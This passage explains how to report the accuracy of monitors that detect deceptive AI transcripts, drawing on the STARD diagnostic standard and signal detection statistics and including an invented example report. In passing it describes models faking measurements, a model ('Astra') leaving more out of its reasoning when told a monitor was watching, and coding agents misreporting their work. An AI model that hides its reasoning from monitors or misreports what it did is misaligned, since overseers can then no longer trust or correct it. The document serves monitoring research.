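Evaluators can sometimes set a threshold without labelled bad examples. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) concerns models that fake the measurements people use to check on them. In one of its datasets, the scores of genuine and faked results formed two overlapping humps. The researchers fitted a bell curve to each hump and chose a cut-off expected to miss 5% of the fakes. The cut-off missed 3.8% with one detection method and 3.5% with another. The approach needs enough fakes to form a visible hump, which rules it out for behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.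 The researchers also warn that real data may have several humps for each kind of result.

### The medical standard for diagnostic tests

Medical researchers had similar trouble comparing diagnostic tests. In 2003, a group of researchers and journal editors published the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, known as STARD. The 2015 revision lists 30 items to include when reporting how well a test detects a disease.

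The STARD checklist includes a table of test results against the true diagnosis and estimates of accuracy with intervals. It doesn't include d' or c, but readers can calculate both from the table. With the four counts from such a table for GPT-5's deception monitor, readers would not have had to guess the base rate.

Several other items apply directly to monitors. Authors should give the cut-off for a positive result and state whether they chose it before seeing the data. They should also say how they handled unclear results and whether the people who made the true diagnosis knew the test result.

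Under STARD, studies should also report how severe the disease was in the patients who had it and what other conditions the remaining patients had. A test can look excellent when researchers compare very sick patients with healthy volunteers, but do poorly on patients who are hard to diagnose. Monitors have the same problem when the bad examples are lies a model was prompted to tell and the good ones are routine answers.

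The comparison with medicine has limits. Unlike tumours, attackers adapt to evade a classifier, and Astra left more out of its reasoning when OpenAI told it that a monitor was reading. Models also change every few months, so an error rate measured on one version may not hold for the next. A report on a monitor should therefore include details that STARD doesn't cover, above all the version of the monitored model and whether anyone was trying to evade the monitor. It should also state whether the rates apply to single steps or whole transcripts.

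### A minimal report

The table is an invented example of a report that would be enough for most purposes. It describes the monitor that flagged 130 of 200 deceptive transcripts and 12 of 1,000 honest ones.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Bad output | A transcript in which a coding agent misreports what it did |
| Unit | One whole transcript |
| Monitored model | One named version, with no instruction to evade the monitor |
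| Threshold | Set on other transcripts for a false-alarm rate of 1%, and fixed before the test |
| Deceptive transcripts | 130 of 200 flagged: H = 65% (95% interval 58% to 71%) |
| By source | 96 of 120 flagged where a prompt asked for deception; 34 of 80 where none did |
| Honest transcripts | 12 of 1,000 flagged: F = 1.2% (0.7% to 2.1%) |
| Sensitivity | d' = 2.64 (2.36 to 2.92), assuming equal spreads |
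| Response bias | c = 0.94 (0.80 to 1.08), reluctant to flag |
| Expected precision | 5% (3% to 9%) if 1 transcript in 1,000 is deceptive; 35% (24% to 49%) if 1 in 100 is |
| Labels | Second readers who hadn't seen the verdicts changed 3 of 100 deceptive labels and 0 of 300 honest ones |

All of this fits on half a page, and most of it can be calculated from counts the evaluator already has. Reported in the style of the GPT-5 card, the same results would be a precision of 92% and a hit rate of 65%. That precision applies only to a test set in which one in six transcripts is deceptive.

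The breakdown by source may be the most important part of the table. The monitor caught 80% of the deception that prompts had asked for but only 43% of other deception (95% interval 32% to 53%). A developer worried about spontaneous deception should assume the lower rate. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, this would reduce the expected precision from about 5% to 3%.

Readers can see from the entry for labels that about 1% of the honest labels could still be wrong, even though a check of 300 found no errors. In the earlier calculation, 1% was enough to halve the false-alarm rate, so the expected precision could be twice as high as the table suggests.

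If the monitor gives scores, the evaluator should also report the low-false-positive end of the ROC curve, where any practical threshold will be. The last column assumes that 1 transcript in 1,000 is deceptive.

| Honest transcripts flagged, of 1,000 | Deceptive transcripts flagged, of 200 | d' | Flags per million transcripts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91 | 2.77 | 2,450 | 19% |
| 5 | 110 | 2.70 | 5,550 | 10% |
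| 12 (threshold in use) | 130 | 2.64 | 12,640 | 5% |
| 20 | 142 | 2.61 | 20,690 | 3% |
| 50 | 162 | 2.52 | 50,760 | 2% |

The values of d' fall slowly as the threshold loosens, which suggests that scores vary somewhat more for deceptive transcripts than for honest ones. The slope of the z-ROC is about 0.8, and d_a is about 2.4. The first row is the least certain, because two false alarms in 1,000 are consistent with a true rate from about 0.05% to 0.7%.

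With this table, a team can choose its own threshold. A team that can read 5,500 transcripts in every million would use the second row and catch 55% of the deceptive ones. Reading more than twice as many would raise that to 65%. No threshold in the table comes close to catching 90%, so a team that needs that rate needs a better monitor.
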